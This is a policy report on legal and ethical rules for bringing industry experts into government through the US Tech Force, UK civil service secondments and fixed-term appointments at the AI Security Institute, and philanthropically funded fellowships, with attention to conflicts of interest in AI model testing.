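OPM put the question to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. The office answered orally on 4 February 2026 and in writing on 3 March. In *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), it concluded that shares promised before government service can generally keep vesting during it.

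The office did not examine a real person or company. OPM asked it to assume these facts:

- Company A is a large, publicly traded technology company with many kinds of customers, including the agency where the employee will work.
- In December 2024, before anyone discussed the Tech Force with the employee, Company A awarded stock units under its standard pay policy. They vest in equal amounts every quarter for three years.
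- Vesting depends only on continued employment, and not on the performance of the employee or the company.
- In January 2026 the employee starts a 12-month government job on unpaid leave. Company A nominated the employee for the programme but did not choose the agency.
- The employee stays out of any matter that affects Company A.

OPM accepted that the vesting shares met the first three elements of the offence, so the legal argument depended on the fourth, whether the shares were compensation for government work. The office had long held that this requires "an intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government service, so receiving outside money while in government is not enough.

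To find out whether such a link exists, the office asks six questions. None of them is decisive alone.

| Question | Answer for Company A | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have substantial dealings with the agency? | It has a contract, but probably a minor one for both | A small agency with a large contract, or a company that relies on federal revenue |
| Can the employee influence the agency for the company? | Probably not, because the employee works on technical projects and stays out of company matters | A policymaking post or poor recusal rules |
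| Has the company expressed an intention to pay for government service? | No, and it will confirm this expressly | Signs that the assurance is unreliable |
| Do the circumstances suggest another motive? | Yes, the company wants to reward past work and keep the employee | A special award close to the nomination |
| Do people outside government receive the same benefit? | Yes, shares also vest during other kinds of leave | Better terms for government service |
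| Does the payment depend on government service? | No, the company set the amounts and dates in December 2024 | Terms that change when the person joins the government |

The office gave little weight to the company's own assurance, since no sensible company would announce an illegal purpose. It gave more weight to how the company treats other employees on leave. The best evidence of a lawful motive is that employees have taken leave for other outside work, such as a job at a charity, and kept the same benefits. A company that has allowed leave only for illness, parenthood and government service shows some preference for government service. The office had not previously settled whether personal leave counted in this comparison, but it now decided that such leave is relevant, although much weaker evidence.

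OPM also said that companies do not need a special "civic leave" policy for public service if they already have a general leave policy and a record of granting leave for other professional work. A civic-leave policy is more useful without such a record, but it must not be more generous than leave for other work. In OPM's example, employees on civic leave kept company health insurance for up to 13 months. OPM warned that this might be a problem if employees who took leave for other jobs did not get the same insurance.

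The department's 1976 advice on White House Fellows supported the conclusion. It said that a company could count the fellowship year towards an employee's seniority, and so towards longer holidays in future, but could not normally pay the employee for several weeks of holiday "earned" during the fellowship itself. The office considered the vesting of old stock units permissible because the company was only counting a year of leave as a year of employment. It admitted that this was less clear-cut than the case of future holidays.

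In the second case, from 2022, the office allowed a Stanford academic on government leave to keep a discounted mortgage from the university. Stanford had discretion over whether to grant the leave, but the discount followed automatically once it did. Company A likewise decides whether to grant leave and makes no separate decision about the shares. The office considered whether it mattered that shares are much closer to cash than a mortgage discount is. It decided that a benefit's purpose counts for more than its form, and that both benefits let people serve briefly in government without losing a long-term commitment from their employer.

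This comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because stock units gain value when the employer does well and a mortgage discount does not. The office relied on recusal to deal with that problem, and OPM had asked it to assume that recusal would happen.

### Conditions and limits

The office had never before considered a payer that directly helped its employee into a paid federal job, as the company does by nominating people. It saw no breach in the partnership itself but was concerned about timing. A company that awards extra shares at its own discretion just before or after it nominates someone may be rewarding that person for going. The office advised OPM to tell partners to make nominations, and any related decisions, only after they have granted discretionary awards. It declined to say how it would treat an award made soon after a nomination.

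New stock units awarded during government service could also break the law in some circumstances. The opinion protects the vesting of earlier awards on their original terms, but does not extend that protection to new ones.

The office's opinion does not cover start-ups or the complicated pay packages of top executives, both of which matter in AI. The office left out start-ups because their pay policies are less settled and they may use shares to save cash instead of to retain staff. Many AI companies are young and privately owned, so their employees cannot safely rely on the opinion without further advice.

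OPM had told the office that a typical participant would be young, fairly inexperienced and on a standard pay package. Yet an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would mainly help the experienced managers. Their pay is more likely to include individual awards, and their leadership role gives them more chances to influence an agency. The legal reasoning may still cover many of these managers, but they fit OPM's description less closely than the young recruits, most of whom don't need the opinion.

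The opinion applies beyond the Tech Force to any company and agency in a similar position, and the office thought that stock options that vest purely with time would not raise a different issue. Kupor pointed out this breadth and promised more exchange programmes. The opinion binds the executive branch, so companies and agencies have good reason to rely on it, but it does not bind the courts and a later administration could withdraw it.

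### An engineer on 18 months' leave

An invented example illustrates what the opinion settles. An engineer at a large, publicly traded AI company has 2,000 unvested stock units, which the company awarded under its standard policy a year before it nominated her. She takes 18 months of unpaid leave to work for a federal agency. Half of the units vest in month 6, while she is in government, and the other half in month 24, six months after her return. Each share is worth $200.

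In month 6 she receives shares worth $200,000. The opinion allows her to accept and keep them if the company set the terms before her nomination, treats staff on comparable leave the same way and does not present the shares as a reward for public service.

The second block is less of a problem under section 209, because she will no longer be a federal employee when she receives it. The company can also count her 18 months away towards the time she must stay employed, as long as it would do the same for other approved leave.

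But she has a financial interest in the company throughout her time in government:

- Before month 6, a 10% rise in the share price adds $40,000 to the value of her 2,000 units.
- If she sells the first block as soon as it vests, the same rise still adds $20,000 to the value of the second.

She cannot sell the second block of shares because she does not own it yet, so section 208, the separate statute on financial conflicts of interest, restricts what she can work on until she leaves the agency. She could modernise a benefits database with few problems, but if asked to test her company's newest model she would have to refuse, even though both deliveries of shares were lawful under section 209. Insider-trading law would also limit her use of what she learned in government when deciding whether to sell.

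A few changes to the facts would also weaken her position under section 209. If the company gave her a $50,000 bonus in month 10 to thank her for her public service, it would be paying her for government work, which the statute forbids. If it stopped vesting for employees who took leave to work at a charity but continued it for her, the difference would count as evidence against both her and the company.

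### The ethics lawyers' objections

Critics of the scheme mostly accept that the shares may be legal under section 209, but they worry about the opinion's assumptions. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that the danger is the conflict-of-interest statute. He said that an official who advises on AI while owning AI stock would have been "a no-go" in the Bush administration, and that it was hard to judge how easy recusal would be without knowing what the participants would do.

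Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, argued that people who join the government from industry should quit their jobs first rather than take leave. Michael Fallings, a lawyer who represents public employees, asked which of their two employers employees on leave would be more loyal to, and expected unforeseen ethical problems.

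If managers had to resign from their companies, they would lose the promised job and, at most companies, their unvested shares. If Kupor is right that few people would accept that loss, most of the managers would not join the government. The disagreement is therefore about whether their experience is worth the added risk, which depends on the work. A manager who helps an agency repair its tax software brings useful experience and may never face a decision that affects the home employer. The case for leave is weaker in AI testing, because the agency may be testing the home employer's models.

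In December 2025 Kupor said that OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues" and did not expect them to stop people from joining. By April 2026 he was somewhat more willing to admit a danger. In an interview with Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, he declined to dismiss the risk of conflicts but argued that government too often lets a small risk outweigh a large benefit. He promised some safeguards and said that OPM would not put someone from the private sector in a position to make a procurement decision.

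That promise covers the most obvious abuse, in which a manager awards a contract to the home employer. But people who don't sign contracts can still affect who wins them. An engineer who writes the technical requirements for a new system, or recommends one type of AI model over another, may favour the home employer's product without meaning to. The promise also does little to prevent conflicts of interest in model testing, where the important decisions are not about contracts. Recusal would have to cover all of this work, and agencies would need to apply it case by case as projects change.

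### How many people have gone

OPM had suggested that participants might start by March 2026, but the first arrived later than it had hoped. By late May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had begun work. The number working rose to about 60 in June. On 17 November Kupor said that "just about 500 engineers" were working for agencies, half the original goal (Alder 2026, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). OPM still expects to reach 1,000.

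Kupor blamed the slow start partly on confusion in agencies' personnel offices, which were not used to hiring from a central list. Background checks also took time. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He was temporarily suspended over the post.

Much less is known about the company managers. Kevin Hennecken, the Tech Force's director, said in late May that the first would start the following week at OPM itself, but did not name the person's company. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) adds that "15 plus" others were waiting for a suitable agency. The November total of 500 does not separate managers from recruits. Unless the number of managers grew quickly over the summer, far fewer than the planned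 100 have arrived, and the scheme's most disputed feature has barely been tested in practice.

There is no public record of a Tech Force participant working in AI testing. The known projects are more routine. OPM wanted its first recruits to look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance, and the housing department wanted help with its ageing systems. LawAI points out that the programme's published list of project types includes deploying AI in agencies but not evaluating AI models. LawAI thinks evaluation would fit the programme and help attract good candidates.

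The US center could in principle take recruits, since Commerce is a participating department and its bulletin covers AI work, but money may be an obstacle. If the center had to pay recruits from its own $10 million budget, one $200,000 salary would use 2% of it, before benefits.

The first managers have served only about six months, so it is too early to say how many will return to their companies. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill from November 2026 that would speed the other recruits' move into permanent government posts. LawAI had recommended something similar, along with placements for federal staff at the partner companies. Kupor also wants federal employees to spend a few years in industry and then decide whether to come back.

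### Part-time officers in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the Army Reserve made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise on the use of commercial technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army expected each of them to serve about 120 hours a year, and they could keep their company jobs without taking leave.

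Reserve service disrupts a company far less than losing a manager for a year or two, and it lets the Army draw on people who would be unlikely to take a GS-14 post. But an executive in the Reserve can work for the company and advise the Army in the same week, so the two roles are harder to keep apart than for someone on leave. The Tech Force opinion offers little guidance on such cases. It concerns full-time federal employees on unpaid leave who have standard pay packages and no part in making policy, and it expressly excludes senior executives' pay.

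## Secondments and fixed-term appointments in the UK civil service

In the UK, a company can lend an employee to a government department and keep paying them, which neither the IPA nor the US Tech Force allows. The UK institute accepts people on these terms, but published records suggest it hires most of its senior outside specialists directly, on contracts of up to two years. One official list from 2025 includes 15 appointments to the institute, none of them secondments. Both routes usually bypass the open competition the law normally requires, so a regulator, the Civil Service Commission, sets limits on them.

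### Fair and open competition

Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, departments must select new civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* defines these terms. "Merit" means appointing the best available person, judged against published criteria. "Fair" means assessing every candidate objectively and consistently. "Open" means advertising the job publicly and letting anyone apply. A panel of at least two people ranks the candidates, and if there is only one post, the department must offer it to the top-ranked candidate.

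A department that ignores these rules may leave its recruit without a valid contract. In 2017 the Employment Appeal Tribunal heard employment claims from teachers whom the prison service had engaged as "sessional workers" without a competition. The government argued that the contracts were void because it had itself breached the 2010 Act. Old Square Chambers' *Civil service employment contracts void* reports that the tribunal accepted this argument. An institute that hired a researcher informally to save time could therefore put that person's employment rights at risk.

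The Act also allows the Commission to make exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission currently permits ten kinds, including work schemes for people with convictions and the return of former civil servants. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) reports that departments appointed 98,328 people in the 2023/24 financial year, of whom 6,977 (about 7%) were appointed by exception.

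Departments can make most of these appointments themselves, but they need the Commission's approval in advance if:

- the job is at Senior Civil Service pay band 2, usually director level, or above;
- the salary reaches the minimum for that band, whatever the grade of the job;
- the appointment will last more than two years;
- the person has had another appointment by exception in the previous 12 months, unless they are returning as a former civil servant.

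Under the salary rule, a software engineer at the UK institute who manages nobody can need the same approval as a director. The institute pays some software engineers more than £88,000, which was the minimum for pay band 2 in March 2018.

### Temporary appointments and secondments compared

Exception 1, for temporary appointments, and Exception 3, for secondments, matter most for AI researchers. Together they accounted for 93% of the 403 requests the Commission received in 2023/24, and secondments alone accounted for 55%.

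| | Exception 1: temporary appointment | Exception 3: secondment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To meet an urgent or short-term need | To bring in someone from an outside organisation |
| Employer | The department | The home employer |
| Pay | The department pays its own salary | The home employer pays, and the department usually reimburses some or all of it |
| Normal maximum | Two years | Two years |
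| At the end | The contract ends | The person returns to the home employer |
| If the department runs an open competition | The appointment is no longer an exception | The Commission still counts it as an exception |

To appoint someone under Exception 1, a department has to show that the need is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition to be practical. The recruit does not need any special skill. Exception 4 covers people with highly specialist skills that the civil service lacks, also for up to two years.

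A publicly advertised competition is "fair and open" only if the department also follows the other rules on panels, criteria and ranking. In 2024, for example, the AI Safety Institute publicly advertised a temporary contract as "not fair and open".

After two years, a secondee has a job to go back to, while a temporary appointee has to win a permanent post in open competition, get an extension approved by the Commission, or leave. The Commission lets departments make some temporary staff permanent without a full competition, but for people appointed under Exception 1 this applies only to the most junior grades, so it would not help a research scientist.

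### What a secondment agreement contains

The Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement*, a guide with template contracts, sets out the usual terms. The home employer, the host department and the secondee all sign the contract. They normally use the home employer's own agreement, so an AI company's lawyers might well write the first draft, but the department can suggest the civil service template instead.

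Under that template, the secondment ends immediately if the secondee's job with the home employer ends for any reason, as an IPA assignment would. Also under the template, if the department turns out to be the legal employer, it can dismiss the secondee, and the home employer must then offer the job back on the same terms.

The department names a manager who directs the secondee's daily work. The secondee cannot sign contracts or make commitments for the department without its written approval. While on secondment, they do no work for the home employer except tasks listed in the agreement, such as a short handover at the start.

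**Pay and reimbursement.** The home employer continues to pay the secondee's salary, bonuses and benefits. The department pays the home employer a fixed sum each month or quarter to cover basic salary and pension contributions, plus any VAT due, because the home employer invoices it. The civil service advises departments not to reimburse bonuses. Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments*, the government's current guide for applicants, also lists national insurance among the costs a host typically repays.

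Suppose that an AI company pays an engineer a basic salary of £150,000 a year and contributes £15,000 to her pension. She also receives £60,000 in bonuses and shares. The company seconds her to a department for a year on the template's terms. Leaving national insurance aside:

- the department reimburses £165,000 for her salary and pension;
- it pays a further £33,000 in VAT, at 20%;
- the company bears the £60,000 in bonuses and shares.

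The engineer's income does not change, and the department spends £198,000. If she took a temporary appointment at the UK institute instead, she would earn at most £135,000 on its advertised scale, and no VAT would be due.

Under the secondment template, the home employer continues to review the secondee's performance and decide on any performance-related pay, with comments from the department. This is convenient for most secondments but would be a serious weakness in AI testing, because a company could end up setting the bonus of someone who was testing its own models or a competitor's. The template is only a starting point, and an institute that took a secondee from a developer would have good reason to change this clause.

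A secondee must follow the Civil Service Code, the Official Secrets Acts and the host department's rules on conduct, confidentiality and security. If the home employer has a stricter rule, the secondee must follow that too. Some of these duties continue after the secondment, including those under the Business Appointment Rules, which can restrict a person's later work. The home employer and the department each promise not to ask for the other's confidential information. If the secondee, the home employer or the department becomes aware of a conflict of interest, they must tell the other two in writing.

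Under the template, secondees get reasonable time off for training and meetings at their home employer's offices, and their home manager is responsible for regular contact. A secondee who had studied a rival's unreleased model would have to be careful not to reveal confidential information about it at these meetings.

Either organisation can end the secondment early by giving the agreed notice. The guide mentions three likely reasons: the secondee takes another permanent job, the home employer urgently needs the person back, or the arrangement is not working. The department can also end it early if the secondee breaks the conduct rules. Since a company can recall its employee, an institute that depended on one secondee for a particular test could lose that person halfway through.

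Civil servants can go on secondment to outside organisations too, but the guide limits this to staff appointed through fair and open competition. An institute researcher on an Exception 1 contract would not qualify. The government's *Loans policy* applies a similar test to loans between departments. The institute's temporary specialists therefore cannot easily spend time elsewhere and come back, though such exchanges might benefit both sides.

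If staff do qualify, the template bars the outside host from trying to recruit them during the secondment and for an agreed period afterwards. The home department tries to return them to a post at the same grade and location but does not guarantee one.

### The institute's class approvals

In 2024 the UK institute told the Civil Service Commission that normal recruitment was too slow for AI specialists, who were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the two organisations dealt with the problem.

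DSIT argued in its business case that the institute had to set up its team and start work quickly to meet an urgent government goal, and that it needed highly specialised AI skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

A department normally chooses a candidate for a senior or well-paid post and then asks the Commission to approve the appointment. With the institute, the Commission instead tried out "class approvals", which let a department make several appointments by exception, within agreed conditions, before it knows who the recruits will be. A "bulk approval", by contrast, covers a group of people the department has already named.

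The conditions covered the type of role and the method of recruitment, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported its appointments to the Commission, which checked that they met the conditions.

The first approval covered a small number of people. As the institute improved its processes and reporting, the Commission gained confidence in them and raised DSIT's allowance. It has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

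Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, said the process enabled it to "compete successfully for highly technical, globally sought-after talent". Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said the process had not lowered standards. Both had an interest in presenting the pilot as a success, and the Commission's account does not give the size of the allowance, how long hiring took or how many candidates the institute interviewed and rejected. Although the interviews can show whether a recruit is good at the job, they can't show whether an open competition would have attracted someone better.

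The Commission's 2024 review of how departments used exceptions examined 550 appointments that departments had made under their own authority in July and August of that year. The Commission was largely satisfied, but found that some departments had asked for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. It advised departments to justify the length of each appointment and plan for what would happen afterwards.

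In December 2025 it asked departments what they had done about these recommendations. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, about half of the organisations had adopted them fully and the rest partly. The review did not cover class approvals, but the same questions apply to them.

### Who appears on the 2025 list

The best evidence on how the institute uses its class approvals is the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025. It records 33 appointments across government, of which the institute made 15, all for 24 months under Exception 1. The other 18 were secondments to other bodies or programmes.

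| Host or programme | Appointments | Type | Length |
|---|---:|---|---|
| UK institute | 15 | Temporary appointment | 24 months |
| Competition and Markets Authority, legal secondments | 12 | Secondment | 5 to 8 months |
| Foreign Office, academic advice | 4 | Secondment | 24 months |
| Department for Education, school improvement | 1 | Secondment | 24 months |
| Digital Secondments Programme | 1 | Secondment | 6 months |

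Seven of the institute's 15 recruits were software or research engineers, some of whom led teams. Four had research or data science posts, including the head of alignment, who leads work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The others were the head of testing, the chief information security officer, a technical programme manager and a technical engagement lead. The institute therefore used class approvals to fill management and security posts as well as to recruit researchers.

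The Commission recorded all of these posts under Exception 1. That exception fits the half of DSIT's business case that concerned the need for speed, but the other half concerned scarce skills, which Exception 4 is meant for. The uniform 24-month terms are harder to explain by urgency alone, since an urgent need may last much less than two years. However, a longer contract would be more attractive to someone who had to leave a permanent job.

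The institute may also have preferred direct appointments because they avoid the need to negotiate with a home employer, reimburse a salary above its own scale or share control of appraisals with a company whose models it tests. Companies may have been unwilling to second their best people. The list does not show which of these reasons mattered.

It also does not show whether the 15 had ties to AI companies. It gives each person's name, job title and length of appointment, but not their previous employer, shareholdings or plans, so someone on leave from an AI developer would appear as an ordinary temporary appointee.

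The list also covers only part of the institute's workforce. It leaves out:

- people below pay band 2 in both grade and salary;
- people who won their jobs in open competition;
- civil servants on loan from other departments;
- people whose appointments the Commission approved one by one;
- people whose names the Commission withheld for confidentiality, and those who accepted a post but never started.

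Six of the institute's entries are dated 24 October 2025, after the period given in the list's title. The dates show when the department notified the Commission, so these people may have started work earlier. The Commission publishes the list every six months, and a later edition covers October 2025 to March 2026, when the pattern may have been different.

Individual approvals appear in a separate monthly list. In October 2025, the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) included several secondments to DSIT, but no entry named the institute. One was for an adviser on the use of AI in science, and another extended the secondment of an adviser on AI and robotics. The November list had no secondments to DSIT, and the January 2026 list had no DSIT appointments.

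The December 2025 list contains a possible exception to the pattern. On 24 December the Commission approved a 24-month secondment to DSIT for Jacob Pfau as a "research scientist", a job title the institute also uses. The entry doesn't name the institute or the home employer, but it records that Pfau had gone through a fair and open competition and had held another appointment by exception within the previous 12 months. DSIT can therefore second a research scientist at this level, and a person can move from one kind of exception to another if the Commission agrees.

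In its *Response* to a freedom-of-information request, DSIT reported three appointments by exception in August 2024, all below the senior civil service. It said that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute, with skills the civil service did not then have. It also described "significant numbers of secondees and fixed term technical hires" across the department, but this does not show how many of the secondees worked at the institute.

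### How the institute sets pay

The institute pays technical staff a normal civil service salary plus an allowance. In one 2024 advert, the allowance roughly doubled the base pay.

| Grade | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L4, the lowest in the advert | £42,495 | £42,505 | £85,000 |
| L6, the highest | £68,770 | £66,230 | £135,000 |

Another AI Safety Institute advert from 2024 offered a base salary of £54,710 with an allowance of between £50,290 and £80,290. At the top of that range, the allowance was almost 60% of the total. Both adverts also offered a civil service pension, to which the employer contributes an average of 27%.

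This design lets the institute pay more for scarce technical skills without promoting engineers to senior management grades. A senior researcher can earn more than a senior manager. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advert listed a salary of £81,000 to £117,800 for a leadership post at an organisation of about 250 people.

The pay range in the table has not changed since the institute was renamed. A later AI Security Institute advert for a research scientist lists the same range.

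A department that cannot pay an allowance of this size can instead bring in a specialist on secondment. The Commission's 2024 review describes a department that needed a systems engineer who could safely run untrusted code in a "sandbox", a computing environment cut off from other systems. The department could not match industry salaries, so it filled the post through a secondment. Model testers need the same skill, because they often have to run an AI agent where it can't cause damage.

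### Secondments elsewhere in government

The civil service has several schemes that bring in outside experts on secondment. They show which terms companies and universities are willing to accept, though none exists mainly to test AI models.

The Sunak government announced the Digital Secondments Programme to bring technology specialists from private companies into departments. Jeremy Quin, then the minister for the Cabinet Office, contrasted secondees with the contractors on whom government spent "a huge amount of money". In Civil Service World's *Digital 'gurus' to be parachuted into government from private sector*, he argued that secondees would be part of the team, though not full civil servants, and might return to government years later.

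The programme concentrates on senior roles, such as chief data officer and senior technical architect. Manchester Digital, a trade body for technology companies, says most placements are full-time and last six to 12 months, while Women in Tech (2026) gives a range of six to 24 months. Some secondees spend two or three days a week in government and the rest in their usual job. Part-time secondments make it easier for a company to spare a senior employee, but they would be a poor fit for model testing because of the risk of leaks.

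Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) tells companies that they will learn how a central government department works and can show that they are contributing to the country's cyber security. It tells departments that secondees will bring critical skills and challenge conventional thinking. The 2025 class-approval list includes only one person from the programme, who spent six months planning and delivering projects at the Government Digital Service.

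The Foreign Office brings in professors on secondment through its Research and Senior Academic Advice Programme, a five-year scheme that gives its teams expert advice on policy and research spending. The four academics on the 2025 list all joined as senior research fellows for two years, the same length as the institute's appointments, but they keep their existing employment.

DSIT runs its own scheme, the DSIT Fellowship, whose fellows are legally secondees. DSIT said the fourth group was due to begin 12-month, part-time placements in policy teams in autumn 2026. According to its guidance for the previous group, the department reimburses home employers only up to the equivalent civil service pay band. At that rate, a university might recover most of a lecturer's salary, but an AI company would recover much less of an engineer's and would have to subsidise the placement.

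Secondments can also help researchers who do not plan to leave science. Elin, a laboratory researcher at RAL Space, a British space research centre, went on secondment to DSIT's Geospatial Commission, which worked on location data. She told Civil Service Careers that she had learnt how scientific evidence influences policy and planned to take some of the team's leadership practices back to her laboratory.

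The closest comparison to a company secondment at the UK institute may be at the Competition and Markets Authority, which investigates mergers and unfair business practices. It takes lawyers from private firms for about six months and gives them experience of its casework. Those firms may represent companies that the authority investigates, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the institute's with AI developers. The authority's 12 secondees on the 2025 list show that a public body can take secondees regularly despite this risk. However, a law firm has many clients, and the authority can keep a secondee away from cases involving them, whereas the institute tests models from only a few leading developers, so a secondee from one of them would have a stake in much of its work.

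The number of secondees from technology companies is difficult to find out because neither of the Commission's lists includes home employers. A second freedom-of-information request to DSIT, in August 2024, was for the names, job titles and pay grades of everyone the department had appointed by exception since the general election. DSIT disclosed only some of this information, and even a full answer would not have shown which companies were lending it staff, because the request did not cover home employers.

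## Fellowships, visiting posts and joint appointments

Some researchers work in government while a third organisation pays their salary, usually a nonprofit with philanthropic donors. Others hold two posts at once, such as a professor who also works at the UK institute or at an AI company. The host usually directs the work, whoever pays for it. Outside funding has caused the most controversy, and two US senators have opened inquiries into it.

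### Three fellowship programmes

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, trains people who know about AI or biotechnology and pays them while they work in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process for the 2027 group. Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. The fellows train part-time from January to March and then approach hosts with Horizon's help, and most receive several offers. Horizon starts paying them a full-time salary when the placement begins, and the host supervises all their work.

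A host that wants a free AI specialist can therefore interview several candidates and choose whom to take, but only from among people Horizon has already approved.

TechCongress, another nonprofit, places technologists with members of Congress and congressional committees. According to TechCongress's *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, early-career fellows report to a senior staff member in the office, research policy, write legislation and help prepare hearings and investigations. Sixteen fellows started in January 2026 (TechCongress, 2026).

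The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the largest of the three programmes. The programme has about 4,000 current and former fellows, according to the University of Chicago, and places them in all three branches of the federal government. Applicants need a doctorate in science or a master's degree in engineering. For 2026–27, AAAS added a group of fellows who specialise in AI and work in Congress, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

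The table compares the three. The AAAS stipend is from *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant* in the grants directory Grantable, and the figure for TechCongress' senior fellows is from its *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | $78,000 (junior), $130,000 (fellow) or at least $190,000 (senior) | $78,000 (early-career) or $96,750 (senior) | $99,000 to $129,000 |
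| Length | 6 months for juniors and 12 for others, with a possible second term | 10 months (early-career) or 12 months (senior) | 12 months |
| Main funders | Philanthropic donors | Grants, including some from Horizon | Host agencies for most executive-branch fellows; societies and donors for many in Congress |
| Who selects | Horizon, then the host | TechCongress, then the fellow and the host | AAAS or a partner society, then the host |
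| Who directs the work | Host | Host | Host |

The annual rates do not reflect differences in length and benefits. An early-career TechCongress fellow receives $6,500 a month, or $65,000 over the ten months. A mid-level Horizon fellow receives $150,000 a year, including $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. That total equals the lowest Tech Force salary, but Tech Force recruits also receive federal benefits.

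Horizon originally limited its pay on purpose, and most fellows earned $105,000 in 2023. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder and executive director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that higher pay might attract people who would not accept a government salary afterwards. The senior level, added for 2027, relaxes that policy for people with about 12 years' experience or more.

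Most of these fellows have no job to go back to. Horizon pays them much as a home employer would, but more than 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government work. The fellowship's donor is therefore often a more obvious outside interest than a former employer.

### Fellows in AI testing

Most fellowship posts concern policy, but at least one programme aimed at AI safety work inside federal agencies. *The AI Safety Fellowship*, a notice from WISP, a group for women in security and privacy, advertised a one-time, 12-month fellowship at $190,000 after President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Possible hosts included the Commerce Department, and the organisers promised that fellows would form the government's first technical team for AI safety. The notice does not show whether any fellows reached the US center.

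After a White House executive order on AI security and a companion memorandum, Horizon started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in mid-2026 to move experienced people into federal offices more quickly. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon's guide for possible applicants, explains why a specialist in model testing might not end up at the US center. The order gave the main jobs in assessing models' cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber defence agency, and gave NIST only a consulting role. Horizon considered the center's future in testing an open question.

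A fellow's access depends on the host. A fellow working for a congressional committee may read draft bills and confidential evidence from an investigation. A fellow in a testing office might work with a developer's unreleased model, subject to the agency's rules and its agreement with the developer. The fellowship body doesn't need to see this material, and a host would have good reason to forbid fellows from sharing it.

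### Where the money comes from

The programmes' finances overlap. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, an entry in a database of charitable funding, lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Together these make up about three-quarters of the Horizon grants it records. The body that places a fellow may therefore not be the original source of the money.

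Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had also helped to fund an earlier group of AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. Although the IPA excludes companies, they can give money to a nonprofit that supports fellows. Corporate donors do not employ these fellows or promise them jobs, so the link is looser than in a secondment, but it can still matter if a fellow helps to write rules that apply to a donor.

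### The posts backed by Eric Schmidt

The dispute over outside funding began at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid people who worked there. In *Playing Both Sides*, a commentary for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Winters (2022) objected that Schmidt had large investments in AI companies and already had considerable influence on federal AI policy.

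Politico published a second report that December, on a larger group of posts. Senator Chuck Grassley summarised it in a letter to OSTP's director the following month. As Grassley (2023) described the arrangement, the money moved in three steps:

1. Schmidt Futures, a company that could not use the IPA itself, gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that could.
2. The federation put the money into its Day One Project, which had more than 20 backers.
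3. The project paid fellows who worked in federal agencies, most of them on science and technology.

By Politico's count, Schmidt had helped to fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials in this way.

The clearest evidence linking the donor to a particular post is a White House email from August 2021, in which an OSTP official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. Aidinoff was a Day One fellow for six weeks, until he became OSTP's acting chief of staff. The email shows that officials matched the donor's money to a named person, but not that Schmidt Futures chose Aidinoff or tried to influence his work.

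Schmidt Futures had already denied any undue influence. In its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), a response to the March report, it said that it was one of 20 contributors to the federation's fund, that a neutral party managed the money, and that OSTP made its own appointments and policy decisions. Schmidt Futures added that a shortage of funds had led OSTP to rely on pooled philanthropic money for more than 25 years.

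The Tech Transparency Project, a technology industry watchdog, disputed this account. Its December 2022 report *Working the Refs* counted at least 24 fellows whom the federation had placed in government, at departments including Energy, Education and Transportation. The report cited an article that credited Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to set up the Day One Project, which would make Schmidt Futures more than an ordinary donor. It also found that one fellow at the General Services Administration, Jonathan Lipman, had worked for Schmidt Futures during the fellowship. The federation removed Lipman from its online list within days of Politico's first report.

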